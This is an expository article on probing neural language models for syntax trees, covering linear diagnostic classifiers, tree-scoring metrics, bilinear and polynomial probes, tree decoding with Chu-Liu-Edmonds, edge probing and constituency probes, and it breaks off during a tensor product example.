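# Probing neural networks for syntax trees: the limits of diagnostic classifiers

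## Diagnostic classifiers, simple labels and syntax trees

A diagnostic classifier is a small model trained to predict a property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Researchers use it because nobody can look at a list of a thousand decimals and see that it belongs to a noun. If a simple model can recover that fact from the activations, then they contain it in some form. "Probe" is the broader term for any model trained to make such predictions while the network itself stays fixed. A diagnostic classifier is a probe that outputs a label from a fixed set, while a diagnostic regressor outputs a number.

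Linguists, however, describe the grammar of a whole sentence with a tree, which is neither a label nor a number.

### Activations and word vectors

A neural network for language turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A series of layers then computes new vectors for every word, each layer using the vectors from the one before. These intermediate vectors are called the network's activations, or its representation of the sentence.

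Much of the work on syntax trees used two English models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. The vectors in ELMo and the larger version of BERT have 1,024 numbers, and those in the smaller version have 768. BERT splits some words into pieces, so Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still study the same kind of vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still describes activations as vectors of some fixed dimension, and the recent language models it covers differ from BERT mainly in scale and training.

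Older word vectors, such as those of word2vec, were static, meaning that each word in the vocabulary had one vector. "Store" had the same vector in "ran to the store" and in "store the flour". ELMo and BERT compute contextual vectors, which depend on the surrounding words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) formally describes the network as a function from a whole text (w₁, …, w_N) to a sequence of vectors (h₁, …, h_N). Only contextual vectors could encode a syntax tree, because a word's place in the tree varies between sentences.

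### Training the classifier

Part-of-speech tagging shows the method at its most comfortable. The standard English tagset has 45 tags, among them NN for a singular noun and VBD for a verb in the past tense, and each word in a sentence gets exactly one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran sentences with hand-assigned tags through ELMo, kept ELMo's weights frozen, and collected the first layer's vector h for every word together with the word's tag. On these pairs they fitted the model

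softmax(Ah + b).

A is a table of weights with 45 rows and 1,024 columns. Multiplying it by the activations h gives 45 weighted sums, one score per tag, and b adds a constant to each score. Because it scores tags this way, the classifier is called a linear probe. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The probe predicts the tag with the highest probability. Training adjusts the roughly 46,000 numbers in A and b and leaves ELMo unchanged.

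Hewitt and Liang trained the probe on 39,832 sentences, and it tagged about 97 per cent of words correctly in sentences outside the training set. For each word, the probe receives only that word's ELMo vector. To tag "store" as NN in one sentence and as a verb in another, it has to use information about the context that ELMo has already encoded in the vector.

### What a high score supports

People usually conclude from a result like this that the network "encodes" the property. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) describes this inference as the standard reading of a diagnostic model, but it is less precise than it sounds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) observes that researchers have taken a good score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without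 defining these terms. The score also depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each of them. Hewitt says more carefully that a probe tests whether the model encodes a property in a manner that this probe can extract.

That qualification is the reason to prefer simple probes. Suppose a network's vectors recorded only which words occur in the sentence and in what order. This encoding would lose no information about the sentence, and as Hewitt and Liang point out, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from such an encoding. A large probe could become a complete tagger or parser, and its high score would be very little evidence about the network underneath. A linear probe is far less able to do this. It can tell nouns from verbs across many words and contexts only if a flat boundary already separates most of the noun vectors from most of the verb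 vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov reviews, recommend using the most complex probe available to get the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. This seems right for that purpose, but people rarely want to know the amount of information. The raw sentence already contains all the information needed to tag or parse it, and nobody would say that a string of letters encodes its own grammar in any interesting sense.

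Low scores are harder to interpret. A linear probe may fail because the property is absent, because the network holds it in a form that weighted sums cannot detect, or because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues give an example of wrongly chosen labels from a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the labels became "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The survey also lists properties that are not linear, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

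### From sentence length to nested arithmetic

Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on static word vectors. The method became more settled over the next few years, as several groups applied it to vectors for whole sentences. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia to test whether classifiers could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a single vector. For length, the classifier chose among eight ranges, and always guessing the most common range would have scored 20 per cent. Classifiers given vectors from a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, scored 82 to 87 per cent.

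A much cruder representation, the plain average of the word vectors, did surprisingly well, reaching 45 to 65 per cent on sentence length. Adi and colleagues traced most of this to the fact that averaging more vectors tends to give a result closer to zero, so longer sentences tend to have shorter vectors. The same averages gave 70 per cent on word order, against 50 per cent by chance, although averaging discards the order. The classifier also received the vectors of the two words it had to put in order, so it probably used the tendency of some English words to come before others, which requires no record of the sentence's own word order.

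The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, which Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema published in 2017. Their networks read fully bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and had to compute the value. The brackets give each sum a tree structure, which can be handled in at least two ways. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results on a stack. A cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and tracks whether it is currently adding or subtracting. After the symbol 3 in the example, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

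Each strategy therefore produces a different sequence of numbers, and a probe can test for both. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear models to predict the two sequences from the memory of their best gated recurrent network, a vector of 15 numbers. They chose linear models so that the probe would read out a value rather than calculate it. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative sequence and 0.52 for the recursive one. A classifier for the adding-or-subtracting switch was right 93 per cent of the time on sums of that length.

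The cumulative probes did well on left-nested sums and badly on right-nested ones, the reverse of what the strategy predicts, since only left-nested sums use its stack. Still, comparing two worked-out hypotheses gives stronger evidence than a single high score. The study also shows how to investigate hierarchical structure within the limits of simple probes. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict one number or label at each step, rather than the tree of brackets, and used their hypotheses about the tree to connect these outputs to it.

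### Dependency and constituency trees

Sentences have no brackets to mark their structure. Take Hewitt's example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in it side by side, yet it is the chef who has no food. A dependency tree records this by linking each word to its head, the word it depends on:

```
was
├── chef
│   ├── The
│   └── ran
│       ├── who
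│       └── to
│           └── store
│               └── the
└── out
    └── of
        └── food
```

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the formal conditions. One word is the root and has no head within the sentence, every other word has exactly one head, and a unique path leads from the root to each word. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Chef" is at distance 1 from "was", although five words separate them. "Store" is next to "was" but at distance 4, because the path goes through "to", "ran" and "chef".

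A constituency tree groups the same words into nested phrases, such as [was [out [of food]]]. Its inner nodes are phrases, whereas every node of a dependency tree is a word, so dependency trees are a more convenient target for a method that starts from one vector per word. Rules can convert one kind of tree into the other, but Kulmizev and Nivre warn in *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) that the conversion is usually heuristic and loses information.

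There is also no single correct dependency tree. In the one above, prepositions and the verb "was" are heads. Universal Dependencies, the most widely used scheme across languages, generally uses content words as heads, and would make "was" a dependent of the predicate that follows it. "Chef" and "was" would then be two edges apart.

The correct trees for training and scoring come from treebanks, collections of sentences with their syntactic analyses. Annotators draw the trees by hand or correct the output of an automatic parser. Most English probing work uses the Penn Treebank, whose constituency trees researchers convert to dependency trees by rule. For other languages, the main source is Universal Dependencies, an open community project. Its *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release, and its May 2026 release (Universal Dependencies,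 2026) holds about 2.3 million sentences.

### Scoring a predicted tree

Unlike a tag, which is either right or wrong, a predicted tree is nearly always partly right. The most common measure in this field is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of the correct tree's edges that the predicted tree also contains, ignoring their direction and any grammatical label. Hewitt and Manning exclude punctuation. The example sentence has eleven words and so ten edges. Suppose a predicted tree matches the correct one except that it joins "was" to "store" instead of to "chef". Nine of the ten edges are right, so the UUAS is 90 per cent, even though the wrong edge implies that the store was out of food, not the chef.

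Scores in the middle of the range are also suspect because a method that uses no network can reach them. Joining each word to the next recovers seven of these ten edges. Hewitt and Manning found that this method scores 48.9 per cent across the Penn Treebank's test sentences.

The directed version, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), is the usual measure for parsers. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the percentage of words with the correct head, and they include the root in their worked example. The same faulty tree scores much lower on UAS. "Was" is still the root, but the head of "store" is "was", the head of "to" is "store", the head of "ran" is "to" and the head of "chef" is "ran". These four heads are wrong and the other seven are right, so the UAS is 7 out of 11, or 64 per cent. UUAS and UAS are therefore not comparable, and comparing a probe's UUAS with a parser's UAS makes the probe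 look better than it is.

The third measure, DSpr, is the Spearman correlation between true and predicted tree distances. It compares only their order, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Hewitt and Manning compute it for each word's distances to the others in its sentence, average the results over sentences of the same length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Here are the distances from "was" to just four words, with invented probe outputs in the second row.

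| Distance from "was" to | chef | ran | to | store | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Output of a fairly good probe | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Tree that joins "store" to "was" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, swapping the order of "to" and "store" lowers the correlation by 0.2. The last row is for the tree with a UUAS of 90 per cent, whose correlation for "was" is −0.24 over all ten other words in the sentence. One misplaced edge can change many distances. A probe can also get the broad order of distances right and still miss many individual edges, which is why studies tend to report both UUAS and the correlation.

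Computing any of these scores requires a probe to output a whole tree or a distance for every pair of words, but softmax(Ah + b) outputs only one of 45 tags. Chrupała and Alishahi noted in 2019 that diagnostic models are easy to apply only to targets that simple classification or regression can predict, which excludes syntax trees.

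## Why a linear classifier cannot output a tree

There are far too many possible syntax trees to give each one its own label, which would be the most direct way to get a tree out of a diagnostic classifier. The tagging probe needed only 45 labels, one for each part of speech.

### One label for every tree

By Cayley's formula, there are n^(n−2) ways to join n words into a tree with undirected edges. That makes 125 trees for a five-word sentence, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* A full dependency tree also has a root, which settles the direction of every edge, and a grammatical label on each of its n−1 edges. With k possible labels, the count becomes n · n^(n−2) · k^(n−1). Hall Maudslay and Cotterell put k at 36 for Universal Dependencies, so a five-word sentence has just over a billion possible trees.

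| Words | Undirected trees | Undirected trees without crossing edges | Trees with direction and 36 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 55 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 10⁸ | 246,675 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁴ |

Real sentences use only some of these trees. The edges of an English tree, drawn as arcs above the sentence, almost never cross. *Dependency Parsing as Head Selection* (Zhang, Cheng and Lapata, 2016) reports that 99.9 per cent of the trees in the Penn Treebank's 39,832 training sentences are projective, a condition that rules out crossing. But even without crossings, there are too many possible trees for a linear classifier. The eleven-word sentence about the chef has about 1.4 million, and a classifier with 1,024 weights for each would need nearly 1.5 billion weights. Even if every training sentence had eleven words and a different tree, 97 per cent of the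 possible trees would have no training example. The classifier would also treat two trees that differ in a single edge as no more alike than two trees with no edges in common.

### One label for every word

Trees also vary in size, but the weight table A has a fixed number of rows. The chef sentence has ten edges, and a twenty-word sentence has nineteen. A researcher could pad every sentence to 50 words and train one linear model that maps all 50 vectors to a score for each pair of positions. This model would have 128 million weights (51,200 inputs times 2,500 outputs), and what it learned about an article in the third position would not carry over to one in the fourth.

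Tagging avoids the problem by running the same small classifier on each word, so that the output grows with the sentence. A linear classifier can output a tree the same way, one word at a time, if each word's label gives the location of its head. One encoding that *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (2023) uses for probing is an offset, the number of words from the word to its head, positive to the right and negative to the left. In the chef sentence, "The" gets +1, "chef" gets +6 because its head "was" is six words later, and "store" gets −2. In *Parsing as Pretraining*, Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020) trained a plain softmax(Ah + b) classifier to predict labels of this general kind.

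A linear classifier can predict the offset from a word to its head only if the word's vector already contains that offset. Adding "quickly" before "ran" changes the offset for "chef" from +6 to +7, although the grammatical relation between "chef" and "was" stays the same. A network could represent that relation without counting the words in between, and this classifier would miss it. The classifier also never uses the head's vector. A more natural probe would use both words' vectors to judge whether one word is the head of the other.

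### Why a linear score for word pairs fails

Let hᵢ be the vector of word i and hⱼ the vector of a candidate head j. A linear probe on the two vectors together computes

score(i, j) = a · hᵢ + b · hⱼ + c,

where a and b are lists of weights, the dots stand for weighted sums, and c is a constant. To choose the head of word i, the probe compares candidates. The difference between two of them, j and k, is

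score(i, j) − score(i, k) = b · hⱼ − b · hₖ.

The comparison does not depend on word i, so the word with the highest value of b · h is the best-scoring head for every other word in the sentence. Its own best-scoring head is the word with the second-highest value, because no word can be its own head. Training cannot fix this, because the terms cancel whatever the values of a, b and c. The result is also the same however much syntax the network's vectors encode.

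The predicted edges always form a star, with one word in the centre and all the others attached to it. For the chef sentence, the best possible star has "chef" or "ran" in the centre and recovers three of the ten edges, while joining each word to the next recovers seven. Choosing the tree with the highest total score gives the same star as before. Each word adds b · h to the total once for every dependent, and each word except the root also adds a · h once, for the edge to its head. The total is therefore highest when the word with the largest b · h is joined to all the others.

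The score needs a term that depends on both words together, and the simplest such term is a product. Suppose one number in each vector records whether the word is singular (+1) or plural (−1), and the probe has to accept pairs that match. Multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch. An additive score cannot separate matches from mismatches, because the scores of the two matching pairs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), always add up to the same total as the scores of the two mismatching pairs. The matching pairs therefore cannot both score higher than the mismatching ones.

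For whole vectors, the corresponding formula is

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ W hⱼ.

This is called a bilinear score. It multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and the table W holds a weight for each product. Equivalently, W turns hᵢ into a list of weights for scoring candidate heads, so each word has its own version of b and the best head can differ from word to word. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, W has about a million weights, some 23 times as many as the tagging probe. The structural probe, described in a later section, uses a squared distance between the two words, which also contains such products when multiplied out.

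Other non-linear functions can also keep the score from being additive. Zhang and colleagues built a parser that scores pairs of words with v · tanh(Uhⱼ + Whᵢ), where U and W are tables of weights and v is a list of weights. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Without tanh, the formula becomes a sum of one term for each word, which is the additive score again.

### Polynomials as the next step after linear probes

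Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, arrive at products by a different argument. Suppose two language models give the same score to every possible next word on every input. Each model computes these scores in its last step as weighted sums of its final activations. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, one model's final activations are then an affine transformation of the other's, meaning an invertible linear mixing of the coordinates plus a constant shift. The models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates. They argue that a family of probes should therefore not depend on that choice, so if one probe in the family reads a property from the first model, another should read it from the second with identical scores.

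They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as finite-dimensional, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list. They prove that, apart from the trivial family that always outputs zero, the only families that meet both conditions are those consisting of all polynomials in the activations up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of two activations, which a score for word pairs needs.

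Lee and Kondor first checked this on artificial data. They hid two values, each +1 or −1, in vectors of 64 numbers and trained probes to tell whether the values were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1 per cent of the time, which is chance, and a quadratic probe was right every time.

The gain in real language models is smaller and depends a good deal on the set-up. Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from other sentences and trained models to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The activations came from three open language models in the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters. For each word they first ran 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, which gave 60 scores per pair, and then tried different ways of combining the scores. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatching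 one, so that chance is 0.5. A linear combination reached 0.733 to 0.755. Adding a single product of two weighted sums raised this to between 0.901 and 0.955, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points depending on the model. (The linear combination probably beat chance because singular words are more common than plural ones, and a sum is enough to pick out pairs in which both words are singular.)

On the raw activations, however, products added only about 3 to 9 points, and the best result was 0.723. Products helped most after 30 supervised probes had reduced the activations to grammatical features. The experiment is good evidence that comparing two words requires a product, but only indirect evidence about trees, because the two words in each pair came from different sentences.

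The theorem is also narrower than its motivation might suggest. Its affine relation is exact only at the final layer, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge, and probing studies mostly find syntax in the middle layers. Nor does the theorem show that small neural networks make bad probes. A network with a fixed number of units can stay in its family when the coordinates change, but the family is not a finite-dimensional space in the sense of the theorem, because the sum of two such networks needs twice as many units. The single-product probe that did best in the agreement experiment is not a complete family by this standard either.

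### From separate heads to a tree

Even a good pair scorer only outputs a number for each pair of words, and a separate step has to turn these numbers into a tree. Picking the highest-scoring head for each word separately does not always produce one. In the sentence "Read this book", for example, "Read" is the root, "book" depends on "Read", and "this" depends on "book". The scores below are invented and include an extra candidate head, ROOT, for the word that has no head in the sentence.

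| Word | Score of ROOT as head | Score of "Read" | Score of "this" | Score of "book" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 4 | – | **5** | 2 |
| this | 1 | 3 | – | **8** |
| book | 2 | **7** | 1 | – |

The best head for "Read" is "this", the best head for "this" is "book", and the best head for "book" is "Read". Every word has one head, but the edges form a cycle and the sentence has no root. There are 27 ways to give each of the three words a head or make it a root, and nine are trees with a single root. For a sentence of n words, one assignment in n is such a tree, so heads picked at random for the 11-word chef sentence would form one about 9 per cent of the time.

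The usual remedy is the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, from the 1960s. It starts with the best head for each word and stops if these form a tree. Otherwise it finds a cycle, treats it as a single unit, recalculates the scores of edges into and out of that unit, and repeats. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) explains that the important decision is where to break the cycle. In the example, the three edges of the cycle total 20. Making "Read" the root replaces an edge scoring 5 with one scoring 4, which leaves 19. Making "book" the root leaves 15, and making "this" the root leaves 13. The algorithm therefore breaks the cycle at "Read", which happens to give the correct tree. Vilares and colleagues use a cruder repair for their word-by-word labels. They attach the first word in the cycle to the root and repeat until no cycle remains.

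Cycles can be rare. Zhang and colleagues picked each word's head separately and got trees for 95 per cent of the sentences in an English development set and 87 per cent in a Chinese one, although nothing in the training required a tree. They ran the tree search only on the remaining sentences. But their scorer used vectors from a recurrent network trained for parsing, and a probe on a language model's frozen activations may well produce more cycles.

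### Is the decoder still simpler than the network?

To output a tree, the decoder needs a scorer that scores pairs of words and a search that assembles the scores into a tree. Chrupała and Alishahi warned in 2019 that predicting a whole structure risks defeating the purpose of the analysis, because the analytic method may be "no simpler than the actual neural model". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell partly concede this when they write that the main distinction between a syntactic probe and a dependency parser is one of "researcher intent".

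"Simple" can mean at least three things here, and the worry is much stronger for one of them than for the others.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a probe can do. A bilinear probe counts as simple by that measure, with about a million weights compared with roughly 340 million in the larger version of BERT. The classifier with one label for every tree would need more than a billion weights for eleven-word sentences, yet it could compute only weighted sums. In Lee and Kondor's agreement experiment, a probe that used all products of the 60 scores did worse than the one with a single product. It scored at least 0.995 on its training pairs but only 0.819 to 0.872 on new ones, so the extra weights mostly helped it memorise.

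The range of functions that the scorer can learn matters more. A bilinear scorer takes only two word vectors as input. Identifying "chef" rather than "store" as the subject of "was" requires knowing that "who ran to the store" is a relative clause. The scorer has no access to the words of that clause when it compares "chef" with "was", so any information it uses about them must already be in the two vectors. The same is true of a scorer with many hidden units, even though it can approximate almost any function of the two vectors. A recurrent layer that processes the whole sentence before the pairs are scored can work out the clause structure itself. Vilares and colleagues left such layers out of their simplest models because they can hide the fact that the word vectors encode syntax poorly. Chrupała and Alishahi's objection applies strongly to these decoders, because once the scorer can learn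 to parse, the researcher has two networks to explain instead of one.

The search is much less of a problem than the trained scorer, because the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm has no trained parameters, follows the same published steps for every sentence, and is easy to check by hand on a short one. It may take many steps to run, but that does not make it hard to understand. Chrupała and Alishahi use the phrase "complex structure prediction algorithms" for both parts of the decoder, but only the scorer can be as opaque as the network.

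However, the search also affects the result because it requires the answer to be a tree. In "Read this book", this requirement corrected a head that the scorer had got wrong. The search returns a tree for any scores, including random ones, so a well-formed tree is no evidence that the network encodes syntax. Random scores for undirected edges would give an average UUAS of 2/n for a sentence of n words, or 18 per cent for eleven words. A simple precaution is to report how many heads are correct both before and after the search.

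### Trees and tags in published studies

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and most current language models. Of these, 147 used probes, and 85 per cent of the 147 reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate did not differ substantially between kinds of syntactic phenomena, though one might expect it to be lower for trees if they are much harder to extract than tags.

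Differences do appear in behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs rather than its activations. Graichen and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,577 accuracy scores from such tests, controlling for the type of model, the resources available for the language, and differences between individual models and studies. Compared with the regression's baseline category, scores were 12 percentage points higher for parts of speech and other lexical properties, and 6 points lower for hierarchical structure, such as recursion and tree depth. Scores for dependency parsing were 4 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

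These figures measure what models output, so they don't directly show whether trees are harder for a probe to extract. They also pool tests that differ in format and difficulty. A model might do badly on deeply nested sentences because it lacks the structure, or because it has the structure and fails to use it.

The probing studies are more relevant to the question, but counting reported successes cannot settle it. Graichen and colleagues note that tagging is easy to set up as classification. A study that looks for whole trees needs a stronger decoder. Similar success rates for tags and trees could mean that the networks encode both equally accessibly, or that the stronger decoders compensated for trees being less accessible. Researchers are also more likely to publish positive results, which would raise the reported success rates for both kinds of study.

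## Replacing the tree with simpler labels

A syntax tree has many properties that fit into a fixed set of labels, such as its depth, the types of its largest phrases, or the grammatical relation between two of its words. An ordinary classifier can predict any of these without scoring every pair of words or searching for the best tree. But each label leaves out part of the tree, and some leave out nearly all of it.

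### Tree depth and top constituents

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduces ten classification tasks for networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Two of them concern the constituency tree. In the depth task, the classifier predicts the length of the longest path from the root to a word. Depths in the data range from 5 to 12, which gives eight classes. In the top-constituent task, the classifier predicts the sequence of phrases directly below the sentence node. For example, the sequence for "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" is ADVP NP VP (adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase). The 19 most common sequences each have their own class, and all the others share a twentieth.

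The labels came from an automatic parser, and each task had 100,000 training sentences. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues chose the sentences for the depth task to remove this correlation. A classifier given only the sentence's length then did no better than one that always predicted the most common depth. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers in per cent.

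| Input to the classifier | Depth | Top constituents |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common class) | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| Average of static word vectors | 32.3 | 63.1 |
| Vector from an untrained recurrent network | 43.1 | 68.8 |
| Vector from the same network after training on English–French translation | 45.7 | 80.5 |

Learning to translate raised the top-constituent score by nearly 12 points but the depth score by less than 3, so a depth score well above chance is weak evidence that a network has learned syntax. Replacing the linear classifier with a small network raised the depth score to 51.7 per cent and the top-constituent score to 81.9 per cent.

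The average of word vectors does surprisingly well on top constituents, as it does on sentence length and word order. Conneau and colleagues suspect that certain kinds of words indicate the top sequence. Questions like "How long before you leave us again?", for example, have a characteristic top sequence and always contain a word such as "how" or "what". The parser's mistakes also affect the scores. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task and found that the parser had got 84 per cent of them right. A network trained to reproduce the parser's trees scored 88.7 per cent on top constituents, so it must have reproduced some of the parser's errors.

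Even perfect scores on both tasks would not establish the tree. Kulmizev and Nivre give "old men and women" as a classic example of one string with two structures. With a verb added, the two trees are:

```
Only the men are old:   [S [NP [NP old men] and [NP women]] [VP left]]
Both groups are old:    [S [NP old [NP men and women]] [VP left]]
```

Both trees have the top constituents NP VP. Both have a depth of 3, because the longest path goes from S through two noun phrases to a word. Even if a classifier predicted both labels correctly, we couldn't tell from them who is old.

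Longer sentences have far more possible trees than labels. Eleven words can be bracketed in 16,796 ways if every phrase has exactly two parts, while the two tasks together allow only 8 × 20 = 160 different answers. That is about 105 trees per answer on average, before counting the different phrase labels each tree could have.

### Edge probing

A more detailed approach is to classify individual parts of the tree. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) called their version edge probing in *What do you learn from context?*, and Chrupała and Alishahi mention it as a way round the restriction to simple targets. The probe receives the network's word vectors and one or two spans, each a stretch of one or more neighbouring words. For a dependency, the spans are a word and its head. In "Atmosphere is always fun", they are "Atmosphere" and "fun", and the correct label is "nominal subject". A constituent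 has only one span, such as "is a global brand", for which the correct label is "verb phrase".

The probe first combines the vectors inside each span into one vector, using a weighted average with learned weights. It then joins the span vectors end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, which outputs a probability for each label. The probe never receives the vectors of words outside the spans.

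Tenney and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The probe scored 95.4 on dependencies and 87.0 on constituents with vectors from the larger version of BERT, compared with 80.2 and 69.0 with BERT's static input vectors. The difference is good evidence that BERT's layers add information about grammatical relations.

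However, an edge probe never has to find the structure. The chef sentence has 55 possible pairs of words, of which ten are edges of the correct tree. A parser has to pick out those ten. The edge probe receives only the ten, in both training and testing, and labels the relation in each. It cannot wrongly attach "was" to "store" because it never receives that pair. Similarly, the constituent probe receives the boundaries of every phrase it labels. Tenney and colleagues say that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that also have to find the spans.

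Knowing the right pair also makes the label easier to guess. If "the" depends on "store", it is almost certainly the noun's determiner, whatever else the sentence contains. This probably explains much of the static vectors' score of 80.2.

Tenney and colleagues ran two further tests with ELMo that help show what context contributes. They gave the probe static vectors again, but let it combine each word with its two neighbours on either side. On phrases, this probe scored as well as one given ELMo's vectors, so most of what ELMo adds there comes from nearby words. But when eight words separated a word from its head, the narrow-window probe did much worse than on neighbouring words, while the score with ELMo's vectors fell by only about 7 points. ELMo's vectors therefore contain some information about long-distance relations, though the test still doesn't show that a probe could find those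 relations unaided.

### Labels for pairs of words

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, used linear classifiers to label pairs of words, then rebuilt whole trees from the labels. In their simpler task, the classifier receives the vectors of any two words in a sentence, joined end to end, and predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both, called their lowest common ancestor. For "ran" and "store" in the chef sentence, this is the verb phrase "ran to the store". The Penn Treebank has 28 phrase types.

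A linear classifier is less handicapped here than it is at choosing heads. Each label L has its own weights a_L and b_L for the two words, so the difference between the scores of two labels, L and M, is

score(L) − score(M) = (a_L − a_M) · hᵢ + (b_L − b_M) · hⱼ + constant.

Both words in a pair affect the difference between two labels' scores, whereas the dependent word cancels out when a linear probe compares candidate heads. A linear probe can therefore use weighted sums to choose a label for a given pair, but it still cannot make the label depend on whether the two words match in some respect.

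With vectors from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the classifier was right 84.4 per cent of the time. It scored 57.9 per cent on a version of BERT with random weights in all layers above the input vectors. On RoBERTa, it scored 66.5 per cent when given only the left word of each pair and 40.8 per cent when given only the right word. Averaging the two vectors instead of joining them lowered the score to 63.9 per cent, since averaging discards the order of the words.

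Even if a probe labeled every pair of words correctly, its labels would not distinguish the two trees for "old men and women left", because each label gives the type of the smallest phrase containing both words but not which phrase it is. In both trees, that phrase is a noun phrase for any two of the first four words and the whole sentence for any pair that includes "left".

Arps and colleagues therefore also needed depths to rebuild a tree. They adopted an encoding that Vilares and colleagues had used, which covers only neighbouring words. The table shows this encoding for the two trees, with S at depth 0.

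| Neighbouring words | Smallest phrase containing both | Its depth if only the men are old | Its depth if both groups are old |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, men | NP | 2 | 1 |
| men, and | NP | 1 | 2 |
| and, women | NP | 1 | 2 |
| women, left | S | 0 | 0 |

The depths now distinguish the trees. One linear classifier predicts the type of phrase, and another predicts the change in depth from one pair to the next. A third labels single-word phrases, such as the verb phrase "left". A fixed procedure then assembles the tree from these labels without searching over possible trees.

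The trees rebuilt from RoBERTa had a labelled F1 of 82.6, meaning that most phrases had the correct boundaries and type. Those from BERT scored 80.4, and those from the randomised BERT 51.4. Arps and colleagues also replaced two thirds of the words with others that occur in similar grammatical positions, which produced nonsense with roughly the original structure. RoBERTa's trees still scored 72.8 when the probe was trained and tested on these sentences.

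This result is much stronger than one about depth or given spans, because the probe outputs a complete tree without being given the phrase boundaries.

This encoding has its own drawbacks, though. A single wrong change in depth shifts the depths of all later pairs unless another error cancels it. The classifier also has to predict how many phrases end at the same point. If "old" describes both groups, two noun phrases end after "women", so the depth drops by 2. As with offsets to the head, a network could represent the structure without recording that number. Each word also gets only one label for single-word phrases, so the procedure cannot recover two such phrases stacked on the same word.

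Errors of this kind can be systematic. Arps and colleagues trained the classifiers twice on RoBERTa, and the two sets of trees matched with an F1 of 96.3. Trees from RoBERTa and another model, XLNet, matched with an F1 of only 81.8. Because retraining the probe changes so little, most of the disagreement between the models must come from differences in their vectors.

### When the network stores words and positions as products

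All of these methods simplify the target so that a linear probe can predict it. A linear probe could also recover a whole structure if the network happened to store it in a suitable form, such as the tensor product representation that Paul Smolensky described in 1990. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains this representation as a solution to a problem with adding vectors. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same representation.

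A tensor product representation describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r binds the filler to the role and gives a table of products, written f ⊗ r. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

Take two numbers per vector and leave out the verb. Let cats = (2, 1), dogs = (0, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes:

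```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object      sum
    2  0               0  0           2  0
    1  0       +       3  3     =     4  3
```

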